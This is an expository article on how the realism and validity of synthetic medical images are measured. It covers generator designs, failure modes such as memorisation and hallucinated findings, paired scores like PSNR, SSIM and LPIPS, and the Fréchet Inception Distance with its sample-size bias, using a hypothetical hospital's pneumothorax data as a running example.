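# Realism metrics for generated images and the validity of synthetic medical data

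## What are synthetic medical images used for, and what would make them valid?

Synthetic medical images are X-rays, CT scans, microscope images and other medical images that a computer program has wholly or partly produced. Many now come from generative image models, or generators, which are neural networks trained on real images to produce new ones of the same kind. Researchers want synthetic images because real ones are expensive to collect and label, hard to share under privacy law, and scarce for rare diseases.

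Researchers usually judge a generator by its realism, meaning how closely its images resemble real ones, either to a viewer or on a numerical measure. The best-known score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using numbers that a neural network extracts from each image. In a visual Turing test, radiologists try to tell generated images from real ones. Neither method directly checks whether an image shows the disease named on its label or whether it copies a real patient's image. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that an image can look realistic and score well while containing an anatomically implausible structure.

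### How a generator learns

A 512 by 512 pixel radiograph is a grid of 262,144 brightness values. Almost all possible grids look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like chests. A generator has to learn which grids look like chests and how common each kind of chest is. It learns this only from examples, without being given rules of anatomy such as that lungs come in pairs.

Two designs dominate, and Sizikova, Badal and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging*, also from the FDA, describe both. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks in competition. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts D to raise the quantity

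E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and adjusts G to lower it, where E stands for an average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. In theory the contest ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones. In practice G can do well for long stretches by making a few convincing types of image and ignoring the rest.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly applying a network that removes some of it. During training, the program adds random noise to a real image in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. Many medical systems use latent diffusion models, which run this process on a compressed version of the image to save computing time.

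Most uses require some control over what appears in the image, which conditioning provides. During training, the network receives each image with a label, an outline of the organs or a radiologist's report. Afterwards, a user can supply a new label or sentence and get an image to match. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared 11 text-to-image generators for chest radiographs, training most of them on 237,388 images with captions drawn from reports. Such a model learns an association between words and pixels, but may never learn the physical constraints or causal links behind them. According to Sizikova and colleagues, this is why generators of this type often produce unrealistic anatomy or findings that should not be there.

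Physics-based simulation avoids that problem in a different way. Engineers build a digital body, add a tumour if they want one, and calculate how X-rays would pass through. They know the anatomy exactly, but the images vary only as much as the digital bodies do. When Kahaki and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated contrast CT scans of the head with scans from patients, the simulated scans covered only a narrow part of the real scans' brightness range.

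### Four uses

Developers most often use synthetic medical images to add to a training set. If they have few examples of a disease, they generate more, or they generate images from organ outlines so that each image is already annotated.

A hospital may also want to share synthetic images in place of its patients' images. Sizikova and colleagues review a study in which DuMont Schütte and colleagues trained networks on GAN-generated chest radiographs and brain CT scans. The networks performed much like those trained on real images, but did worse as the number of diagnostic classes grew.

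Testing a medical AI is a more demanding use of synthetic images than training one. A simulator can produce images of the same breast at several radiation doses, or with a mass of several sizes, which no one could ask of a patient. One simulated trial comparing two kinds of breast imaging reproduced the result of a clinical study of hundreds of women, but it relied on physical simulation, so it provides little evidence about images from a trained generator. Sizikova and colleagues hold that test images must meet stricter requirements than training images, because a performance estimate is accurate only if the test set represents the intended patients. Another reason is that a test on real patients can reveal when poor training images have weakened a model, but there may be no later check to reveal when poor test images have distorted the performance estimate.

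The fourth use is teaching. Dutt and colleagues mention diagnostic training and simulating rare conditions as possible benefits. A trainee might see fifty synthetic examples of a disease that appears in the clinic once a year.

### Fidelity, coverage, utility

Realism is the loosest term in this field because it covers both a radiologist's impression and a computed score. Fidelity is a narrower term for how close individual generated images are to real ones in a chosen feature space. A feature extractor, which can be a trained network or a fixed set of measurements, defines this space by turning each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists can represent the difference between two images. Coverage is how much of the variety in the real images the generated set reproduces. Utility is how well the generated images serve a task, usually training a model that researchers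 then test on real images. Validity is whether the evidence supports using the generated images for a stated purpose.

These properties come apart in the results of Dutt and colleagues. A generator named LLM-CXR had the highest precision of the 11, a measure of fidelity: 78% of its images fell within the region of feature space that real radiographs occupy, against 67% for a generator named Sana. Yet only 4% of the real radiographs fell within the region that LLM-CXR's own images occupied, against 61% for Sana. (A different measure of coverage put the two much closer, at 0.46 and 0.55, so the size of the gap depends on how one measures it.)

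Neither property reliably predicts utility. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older general-purpose generator, had an FID-type distance of about 125 from the real radiographs, compared with 54 for Sana's (lower is closer). Yet adding images from either generator to a real training set raised a disease classifier's average AUC from 0.73 to 0.76. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one.) Dutt and colleagues then trained a different model to outline the collarbones. Adding Stable Diffusion's images reduced the overlap between predicted and reference outlines from 0.669 to 0.593, on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding Sana's left it almost unchanged at 0.667. They suggest that the weaker generator gets the layout of the chest right but makes the bones look smooth and waxy, which matters much more for tracing an edge than for spotting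 a large heart. The reference outlines came from another AI model rather than from radiologists, so the exact overlap figures deserve some caution. Still, the difference between the two tasks makes it hard to justify any single ranking of the generators.

Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different meanings of "fidelity". Sizikova and colleagues write that a high-fidelity dataset should have high utility, while *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) objects that a higher-fidelity dataset may be less useful if it is less diverse. The claim is plausible if fidelity means matching the whole statistical pattern of the patient data, including its variety, but the objection is right if fidelity means only how closely individual images resemble real ones.

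### Three ways to fail

Mode collapse occurs when a generator fails to produce some kinds of image present in the real data. Suppose a generator of brain scans places every tumour in the frontal lobes, though its training scans also had tumours elsewhere. Even if each image is excellent, a detector trained on them may miss a tumour in the cerebellum. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metrics that Matter* that such collapse can leave clinical tools biased against rare conditions.

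Memorisation occurs when a model reproduces its training images exactly or nearly exactly. A synthetic chest X-ray might show a real woman's curved spine, healed rib fractures and pacemaker, and anyone with her earlier X-ray could recognise her. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) reports that latent diffusion models can copy patients' images, including three-dimensional scans.

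A hallucinated finding is an anatomical or disease feature that the generator added without basis in the patient or the label. For example, a generator asked for an image of a healthy chest might draw a small nodule in the right lung. The image is then added to the training set as "healthy", which pushes a model trained on it toward ignoring nodules.

How much each failure matters depends on how the images are used. A memorised radiograph is a serious privacy breach in a public release, but may be only a minor waste in a training set that never leaves the hospital. A missing tumour location can ruin a test set but do no harm in an introductory lecture.

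### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science have a detailed account of this dependence on use. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientific models should be assessed by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. She defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Whether it does depends jointly on the target that the model represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. A very accurate model can fail because its users cannot understand it, and a later step can correct a crude model's errors so that it succeeds.

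Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the account to data. In their example, a meteorologist adds up a year of weekly readings from a rain gauge that loses some rain to the wind, and her total is within 8% of the truth. The same readings are adequate for estimating annual rainfall to within 10%, but not to within 5% unless she also has wind records and a formula for correcting the loss. They add that less faithful data are sometimes better, especially for teaching, because a learner may not be able to find the pattern in a more detailed record. A textbook-clear synthetic X-ray could therefore be good for a first lesson but a poor guide to the cases seen in an emergency department.

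Deo and colleagues apply this standard to medical image generators. Parker distinguishes direct tests of adequacy, which try the model in a sample of its intended uses, from indirect tests, which measure its performance elsewhere and need an argument connecting that performance to the intended uses. If images are meant to improve a detector, the direct test is to train the detector with them and try it on real patients. A realism score is indirect evidence. It supports using the images for this purpose only to the extent that the differences it measures are the ones that affect the detector's performance. Kahaki and colleagues, whose software computes several such measures, accordingly set no universal pass mark and state that their results do not establish clinical validity or fitness for a particular use.

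One objection is that the standard is too strict, since evaluators will often be unable to tell whether something is adequate. Parker replies that they can look for a less demanding purpose that the evidence does support. This advice applies well to medical images. A synthetic set too unreliable for estimating a detector's accuracy might still show whether the detector does worse as lesions get smaller.

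Drawing on a case from microbiome research, Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluating data when different people make and use them. This problem applies to publicly shared synthetic images, because whoever generates them cannot foresee every use. Good documentation helps, but the eventual user still needs to test the images. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) report in *Metric Hub* that the EU AI Act also considers intended purpose, requiring the datasets behind high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for that purpose.

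### A hospital with 100 collapsed lungs

A hypothetical hospital holds 10,000 chest radiographs, each from a different patient. Of these, 100 (1%) show a pneumothorax, in which air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has partly or wholly collapsed. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) describes the typical appearance as a sharp, dark region along the edge of the lung with no visible blood vessels. The hospital wants synthetic radiographs to train and test a pneumothorax detector and to share with other institutions.

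For training, the images labelled "pneumothorax" must show one and the images labelled "healthy" must not. The collapsed lungs should differ in size, side and position, and should not just be slight variations on the same 100 patients. Most importantly, the detector must do better on real radiographs that were not used to train the generator. The images don't need to look real to a radiologist. They also shouldn't keep the 1% rate of pneumothorax, since they are made to raise it.

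Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many radiographs labelled with the diagnosis also show the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that, among real radiographs without a pneumothorax, a model's average confidence that one was present was higher when a drain was visible. If 75 of the hospital's 100 cases have drains (the proportion that *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built into its training data to study the problem), a generator asked for a pneumothorax will probably draw a tube most of the time. A detector that learns to find tubes won't help a patient whose collapsed lung hasn't been noticed yet, because that patient has no drain. The synthetic set therefore needs images that show each without the other.

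Shared images must also not let an outsider identify a patient or learn that a particular person was in the collection. The 100 pneumothorax patients may be the most exposed, because Dutt and colleagues found a higher re-identification risk in synthetic radiographs showing disease than in healthy ones. The images must also suit the recipients' planned use, so the hospital would have to document how it made them, from which patients, and what it has and has not checked. Such information easily goes missing. In a set of synthetic tissue images that Kahaki and colleagues examined, about 44% of the accompanying data fields were empty, compared with 12% for the patient images, although the synthetic images themselves matched the patient images fairly well.

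Testing a detector is the most demanding use. The synthetic patients have to resemble the patients the hospital will use it on, including those with the small, untreated collapses that are easiest to miss. Someone must confirm that each image matches its label. The generator and the detector should learn from different patients, or the detector's score will be inflated by test images that resemble its training data. The share of images that show a pneumothorax also affects how often an alarm is right. At the hospital's 1% rate, a detector that catches 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of other chests will raise 90 true alarms and 990 false ones per 10,000 radiographs, so about 8% of its alarms will be right. On a synthetic set that is half pneumothorax, 90% of them would be.

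A large synthetic test set can also give a misleading impression of precision. With 100 real cases and a true detection rate of 90%, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points either way. With 5,000 synthetic cases the margin shrinks to less than one point, but it applies only to the detection rate on synthetic images. If collapsed lungs are easier to detect in generated images than in real ones, a larger set gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The hospital would have to show that the two rates agree, and it has only 100 real pneumothorax cases with which to do so.

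## What do scores that compare an image with a real counterpart measure?

Some generated images have a real counterpart that shows what they should look like. Radiotherapy planning, for example, relies on CT scans, and a generator can produce a substitute CT from a patient's MRI scan, a task called image-to-image translation. If the same patient also had a real CT, developers can compare the two directly. Counterparts also exist in reconstruction, where a program builds an image from incomplete or low-dose measurements, and in super-resolution, where it adds detail to a coarse image. For these tasks, developers can start with a complete, detailed scan, discard some of the data and check how well the program recovers the original.

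Scores that compare an image with a real counterpart were the most common kind in the 28 papers that Deo and colleagues reviewed. The two standard ones are the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). A newer one, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network.

### PSNR and the erased nodule

PSNR is a rescaled version of the mean squared error (MSE). For a generated image x and its real counterpart y, each with N pixels,

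MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. Each fall of 10 dB means a tenfold rise in the mean squared error.

PSNR can penalize a harmless change more than a dangerous one. Suppose a generator reproduces a 512 by 512 chest radiograph, with intensities from 0 to 1, but leaves out a 10 by 10 pixel nodule that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. The squared errors add up to 4 (100 pixels, each wrong by 0.2), which over 262,144 pixels gives a mean squared error of about 0.000015 and a PSNR of about 48 dB. If the generator instead keeps the nodule but makes the whole image 0.02 brighter, a radiologist might not notice, and could undo the change with the brightness control. But every pixel is now wrong by 0.02, so the mean squared error is 0.0004 and PSNR falls to about 34 dB. That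 error is about 26 times larger, the same as if the generator had left out 26 such nodules.

Scoring only a 20 by 20 pixel square around the nodule reverses the order, because the erasure drops to 20 dB while the brightening stays at 34 dB. Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, advise researchers to consider whether some regions need their own evaluation. Scoring a region separately helps if developers know where the nodule is, but it helps less with hallucinated findings, which could appear anywhere.

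### SSIM

SSIM compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a patch x of the generated image and the matching patch y of the real one,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. They are usually (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of pixel values. Identical patches score 1. The program typically slides an 11 by 11 pixel window across the image and averages the scores.

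In the example above, SSIM fixes only part of the problem. A mid-grey patch that becomes 0.02 brighter still scores above 0.999, so the harmless change barely lowers the score. But only 400 window positions touch the nodule, and even if all of them scored zero, the average for the whole image would be about 0.998. SSIM can also heavily penalize small brightness changes in dark areas. If the generator raises a patch of black background from 0 to 0.02, the patch scores 0.2, and many medical images have a lot of black background.

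### LPIPS

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed LPIPS because pixel-based scores often disagree with human judgements of similarity. To compute it, a program passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, often AlexNet. At each of several layers, the network produces a grid in which every position holds a list of numbers describing part of the image. The program scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight, then squares the results and adds them up. It averages these sums over the positions in each layer, then adds up the layer averages. The result is a distance, so a lower score means the images are more similar.

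The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Even before the researchers fitted the weights, AlexNet's features matched 68.9% of the judgements, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for plain pixel error. Guessing would match 50%, and people themselves matched only 73.9%.

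The evidence therefore supports LPIPS over PSNR and SSIM as a measure of how similar two images look. However, the people in this study spent about three seconds on each small piece of a photograph, which is a very different task from looking for a tumour on a scan. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) also point out in *M3-Score* that LPIPS inherits the bias of a network trained on photographs.

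### Missed tumours and a preference for blur

Breger and colleagues made five versions of one MRI scan by raising the contrast, changing the brightness, cutting a hole in the image, adding noise or compressing the file. All five had the same PSNR, and neither SSIM nor LPIPS singled out the one with the hole.

Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, ran a more systematic test on brain MRI scans from 100 patients with tumours. They applied 11 distortions at five strengths. Six experienced researchers helped them adjust the distortions so that equal strengths would look about equally bad. One distortion mirrored part of one half of the brain onto the other, which typically added a second tumour or removed the only one. This hardly changed most of the 11 paired scores. PSNR was among the more sensitive, but Dohmen and colleagues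 judged it inadequate for this purpose. Using a segmentation model worked much better. When it outlined the tumours in the original and altered scans, the overlap between the outlines fell as the alteration grew.

Blurring also had little effect on most of the scores, partly because measures such as PSNR and SSIM can penalise misplaced detail more than missing detail. Suppose a patch of real tissue has fine grain with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the generator cannot predict where each speck will fall. If it draws realistic grain in the wrong places, both its own specks and the real ones add to the error, and PSNR is about 23 dB. If it draws no grain, only the real specks add to the error, and PSNR rises to 26 dB. SSIM also rises, from about 0.15 to 0.26. A developer who picks the generator with the best score may therefore pick one that leaves out detail it cannot predict.

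This can matter for diagnosis. In one of Breger and colleagues' examples, five programs reconstructed a CT image of a lung with a tumour from simulated data at less than a tenth of the clinical X-ray dose. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all ranked ItNet first, even though it had made the tumour harder to see, smeared the soft tissue and turned some of the noise into structures that were not in the original. FBPConvNet best preserved the tumour's shape but left visible grain in the image, and it came second to last.

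### Position and intensity

Differences that have no medical importance can also lower paired scores. If a patient moves between the real MRI and the real CT, even a perfect translation will not line up with its target. Dohmen and colleagues found that a shift of 1% of the image width, or 2.4 pixels, clearly lowered most scores. Breger and colleagues report that a blurred scan of a microscope slide scored higher than a sharper one on PSNR and SSIM because the scanner's position had changed slightly between scans. LPIPS, which tolerates small shifts better, ranked the two correctly. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) describes how SSIM, when applied to photographs of the retina, can miss small changes that matter medically and yet react to a harmless displacement.

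Intensity is a particular problem in MRI because the same tissue can have different pixel values on different scanners or software versions. Researchers therefore normalise the images by rescaling the values to a common range, and the score depends on how they do this. Halving MAX also lowers PSNR by 6 dB without any change to the images. When Dohmen and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the raw scans, PSNR and SSIM fell sharply, but normalising the images eliminated this drop. They advise against using PSNR for synthetic MRI and ask researchers to report their normalisation in full, since scores from different papers may otherwise not be comparable.

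*Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* shows how much images can be processed before they are scored. The researchers rescaled every image to run from 0 to 1, adjusted the generated scan's spread of intensities to match the real scan's, and scored only the area inside the body. Leaving out the surrounding air is sensible, because air is easy to generate correctly and would inflate the score. Matching the intensities is more debatable because it uses the real scan to correct the generated one, so the score barely reflects errors in overall brightness or contrast.

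### Do the scores agree with experts?

Breger and colleagues (2025) selected their examples of failures, so the examples don't show how often the scores go wrong. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely checked such scores against expert judgement in clinical imaging. *A study on the adequacy of common IQA measures for medical images* (Breger, Karner and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger checks. Four radiologists, one of them a trainee, and a radiographer rated 2,018 chest radiographs for general diagnostic use. Each image was a real X-ray reprocessed with changes to settings such as contrast, sharpness and noise reduction, and the raters compared it with the version that used the hospital's preferred settings.

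The table shows how well several scores reproduced the order of the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It also covers photoacoustic images, which combine light and ultrasound, and two collections of greyscale photographs. HaarPSI, which is based on wavelets, and VSI, which is based on visual salience, are two more paired scores.

| Score | Photographs | Photographs, multiple distortions | Photoacoustic images | Chest X-rays |
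|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SSIM | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| HaarPSI | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| VSI | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

PSNR and SSIM are clearly of some use here. They also passed a simpler test in the same study, in which every paired score fell as MRI reconstructions got worse. But they agreed with the experts less well than LPIPS and HaarPSI did. Breger and colleagues conclude that the scores generally work better on photographs than on medical images. The type of damage seems to matter too, since SSIM did slightly worse on photographs with multiple distortions than on chest X-rays. A score that works on one kind of medical image can also fail on another. For example, VSI tied for best on chest X-rays but was almost unrelated to the ratings of photoacoustic images.

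The researchers changed only the processing of the chest radiographs, so none had an added or missing lesion. The correlation of 0.82 for LPIPS is therefore good evidence about contrast and sharpness, but not about whether LPIPS would detect an erased nodule.

Expert ratings also have limits. In *CBCT-IQ* (2026), a collection of cone-beam CT images, several paired scores ranked scanner settings in the same order, although experts had rated those settings as equal. The researchers infer that the scores detect differences too subtle for people to see. That is plausible, but such differences may not affect any diagnosis. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the quality an image needs depends on the clinical question, and neither a general rating nor a computed score determines the quality needed.

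### With and without a target

A good paired score shows that an image agrees with a known target, averaged over the image and in the respects that the formula compares. This is valuable evidence in image translation and reconstruction. A synthetic CT could look real and still show the wrong anatomy for the patient, and comparing it with that patient's real CT can expose the error if it is large enough.

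Developers who render images from a three-dimensional model can sometimes make one to match a particular real image. In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026) reproduced one photograph of virus-infected cell cultures at three levels of realism. The medium version scored slightly higher than the most realistic one on both PSNR (19.95 against 19.90 dB) and SSIM (0.797 against 0.781). LPIPS ranked all three in the same order as the researchers did, but the top two differed by only 0.004.

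The hospital that wants new images of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) cannot compare them with real counterparts, because its synthetic patients do not exist. Some researchers instead find the nearest real image to each generated one, by pixels or by features, compute a paired score for the two and average the results. Deo and colleagues call such methods heuristic and say that they lack rigorous theoretical justification. If the search includes the training images, a generator that copied the hospital's 100 pneumothorax cases would get a perfect score. A medically correct image of a collapse unlike any of the 100 would score worse, though it might be a more useful addition to the training set.

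## How does the Fréchet Inception Distance compare two sets of images?

A synthetic patient has no real counterpart, but developers can check whether a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this using Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs from the public ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds, vehicles and household objects.

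### The Inception Score

An earlier measure, the Inception Score, dates from 2016 and uses the same network. For each generated image x, the network outputs p(y|x), its probability for each category y. The average of these probabilities over all the generated images is p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is

IS = exp( E[ Σ p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) ] )

where the sum runs over the categories and E is the average over generated images. The sum measures how far the probabilities for one image differ from the overall mix. The score is therefore high when the network confidently assigns each image to one category and the images cover many categories. It can range from 1 to 1,000. A generator that drew the same dog every time would score 1. A generator that drew one unmistakable picture for each category would score 1,000, even if it could make only a single picture of each.

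Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to fix the main drawback of the Inception Score, which is calculated without using real images. This is a serious problem in medicine because ImageNet has no category for a collapsed lung. If Inception gave every chest radiograph the same probabilities, 10,000 genuine radiographs would get the worst possible score. *medigan* (2022), which describes a library of medical image generators, sets the Inception Score aside because it lacks a comparison with real data and relies on a network trained on photographs.

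### The three steps of FID

First, a program resizes each image to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through Inception. Inception expects red, green and blue channels, so the program copies a greyscale radiograph into all three. The program keeps the output of the network's last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers called the image's features, and ignores the category probabilities. Each image is then a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and each set of images is a cloud of points.

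Second, the program summarises each cloud by its mean and its covariance. The mean m is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance C is a 2,048-by-2,048 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Because the table is symmetric, only about 2.1 million of its entries need to be estimated.

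Third, the program compares the real images' mean and covariance, m₁ and C₁, with the generated images' m₂ and C₂:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

The first term is the squared distance between the means, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists' entries. In the second term, Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a table's diagonal entries, so Tr(C₁) and Tr(C₂) are the total variances of the two clouds. The matrix square root (C₁C₂)^½ is the table that gives C₁C₂ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, the square root equals C₁ and the second term is zero.

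With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the generated images. The first term is (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and the second is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the FID is 0.5.

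The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one bell-shaped cloud must move to form the other. In the example, halving each real value and adding 0.5 produces the generated values with the least movement, and the average squared distance moved is again 0.5.

Different faults can produce the same FID. If the generated images had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, they would vary too much instead of too little, but the FID would still be 0.5. *What FID Hides* (2026) points out that several later variants of FID also don't distinguish too much variation from too little.

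With two or more features, the formula also detects wrong combinations of them. Suppose that, in images of a pneumothorax, one feature responds to darkness at the edge of the lung and another to missing blood vessels. Both have the right mean and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and zero in the generated ones. Each feature matches when measured separately, but the FID is 0.42 because the generator doesn't reproduce the tendency of the two signs to appear together.

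### Why only means and covariances?

Two distributions are identical if every function in a rich enough family, including cubes, fourth powers and higher powers, has the same average under both. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance. They treated the features as Gaussian (bell-shaped) because a Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions beyond a given mean and covariance.

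Inception features don't fit FID's Gaussian assumption well. They are never negative, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. Two sets of images whose features have differently shaped distributions can therefore have the same mean and covariance, and so an FID of zero.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, including blurring them, adding noise, covering parts with black rectangles and mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage increased, while the Inception Score was erratic. *Demystifying MMD GANs* reports a similar test in which the Inception Score behaved more consistently, so its erratic results may partly depend on how the test is run. Both tests used obvious damage to photographs, so they provide little evidence of how either score responds to small lesions.

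### The effect of sample size

The formula assumes exact means and covariances, but developers have to estimate them from a limited number of images. On average, errors in these estimates raise the FID. For example, when both sets come from the same source, the correct distance is zero, and since the FID cannot be negative, errors can only raise it.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* demonstrates this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its training and test images are all real, so the distance between the two sets should be close to zero. But with 10,000 images from each, the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the number of images grew.

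Most of the difficulty comes from estimating the covariance. A set of n points can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. If the hospital uses its 100 pneumothorax cases as the reference set, the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,949 of the 2,048 directions. A generator that correctly varies in those directions will appear to vary too much.

Even 2,048 images are far too few for an accurate FID. Suppose, as a simplification, that the features were independent and equally variable, and that a generator reproduced their distribution perfectly. The FID should then be zero. But if a developer compared 100 generated images with the exact real mean and covariance, the FID would be about 1.6 times the total variance of the features. It would be 0.30 times the total variance with 2,048 images, 0.05 times with 10,000, and 0.01 times with 50,000. Inception features are correlated, which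 makes the real error smaller, but it shrinks just as gradually as images are added.

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error, because every result includes roughly the same upward bias. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) computed the FID of StyleGAN, a face generator, 50 times with 50,000 new images each time. The results had a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.04. A developer could easily mistake this close agreement for accuracy.

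FID's bias differs between generators, so the common remedy of comparing them on the same number of images can still rank them incorrectly. Chong and Forsyth show that the bias is approximately K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 10.0 and a K of 20,000, while generator B has a true FID of 10.5 and a K of 5,000. With 10,000 images each, A scores 12.0 and B scores 11.0, so B appears better. With 50,000 images each, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.6, which is the correct order. Chong and Forsyth saw a similar reversal between two separately trained copies of the same design. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives an artificial example with 2,048 features in which even 50,000 samples reliably produce the wrong order.

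### FID-infinity and the 2026 estimators

If the bias is close to K/N, developers can estimate and remove it. Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 images and compute FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, starting at 5,000. They plot each result against 1/N and fit a straight line. The line's value where 1/N is zero, which corresponds to infinitely many images, is called FID-infinity (FID∞). For generator A above, the line through 12.0 and 10.4 reaches 10.0 at that point. When they tested several real generators, lines fitted to 50,000 images accurately predicted the FID for 100,000.

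In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (October 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues worked out how many images these methods need. For d Gaussian features and a fixed accuracy, the number grows as d² for the standard calculation and as d^1.5 for FID∞. With their own method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), it grows only as d, and they proved that no method can do better. For 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million and d^1.5 is about 93,000, though these are not exact minimums because each method also has its own constant factor.

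Squaring an error adds an upward bias because the square is never negative, but the product of errors from two separate batches of images averages to zero. RTD therefore starts from a rough estimate of the covariance, rewrites the rest of the distance as a series of such products, and estimates them from separate batches. Chen and colleagues also extended FID∞ by fitting a curve instead of a straight line and giving more weight to the more reliable points. They call this method VALE, and its second-order version VALE₂.

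The table shows the methods' average error on seven ImageNet generators for different numbers of generated images. An RTD estimate from 300,000 images serves as the correct value.

| Generated images | Standard FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

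Using RTD to set the correct value might favour RTD, but RTD was also the most accurate method at 50,000 images when Chen and colleagues set that value with the standard calculation or FID∞. It failed at 10,000 images, which shows that the best method in theory can be the worst on a small sample. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for 50,000 images and VALE₂ for 10,000.

These corrections help less in medicine than one would expect from the table, because they treat the real images' mean and covariance as known. That is reasonable for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. The hospital can easily generate another 50,000 images of collapsed lungs, but it has only 100 real ones, and none of these methods removes the error from having so few.

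### What counts as a low score?

FID has no natural pass mark. The value depends on how many images there are, how much they vary and how the program processed them. Developers therefore need a real-to-real baseline, the score from comparing one set of real images with another.

The hospital could divide its 10,000 radiographs into two halves, A and B, and train the generator on A. The FID between A and B is the baseline. The hospital could then compute the FID between 5,000 generated images and B. If the baseline is 6, a generator that scores 7 does about as well as more real images would, while one that scores 30 does much worse. Both comparisons must use the same number of images, and the halves must contain different patients, because repeat images of the same people would make the baseline too low. A generator that copied A would match the baseline exactly, so matching it doesn't show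 that the images are new.

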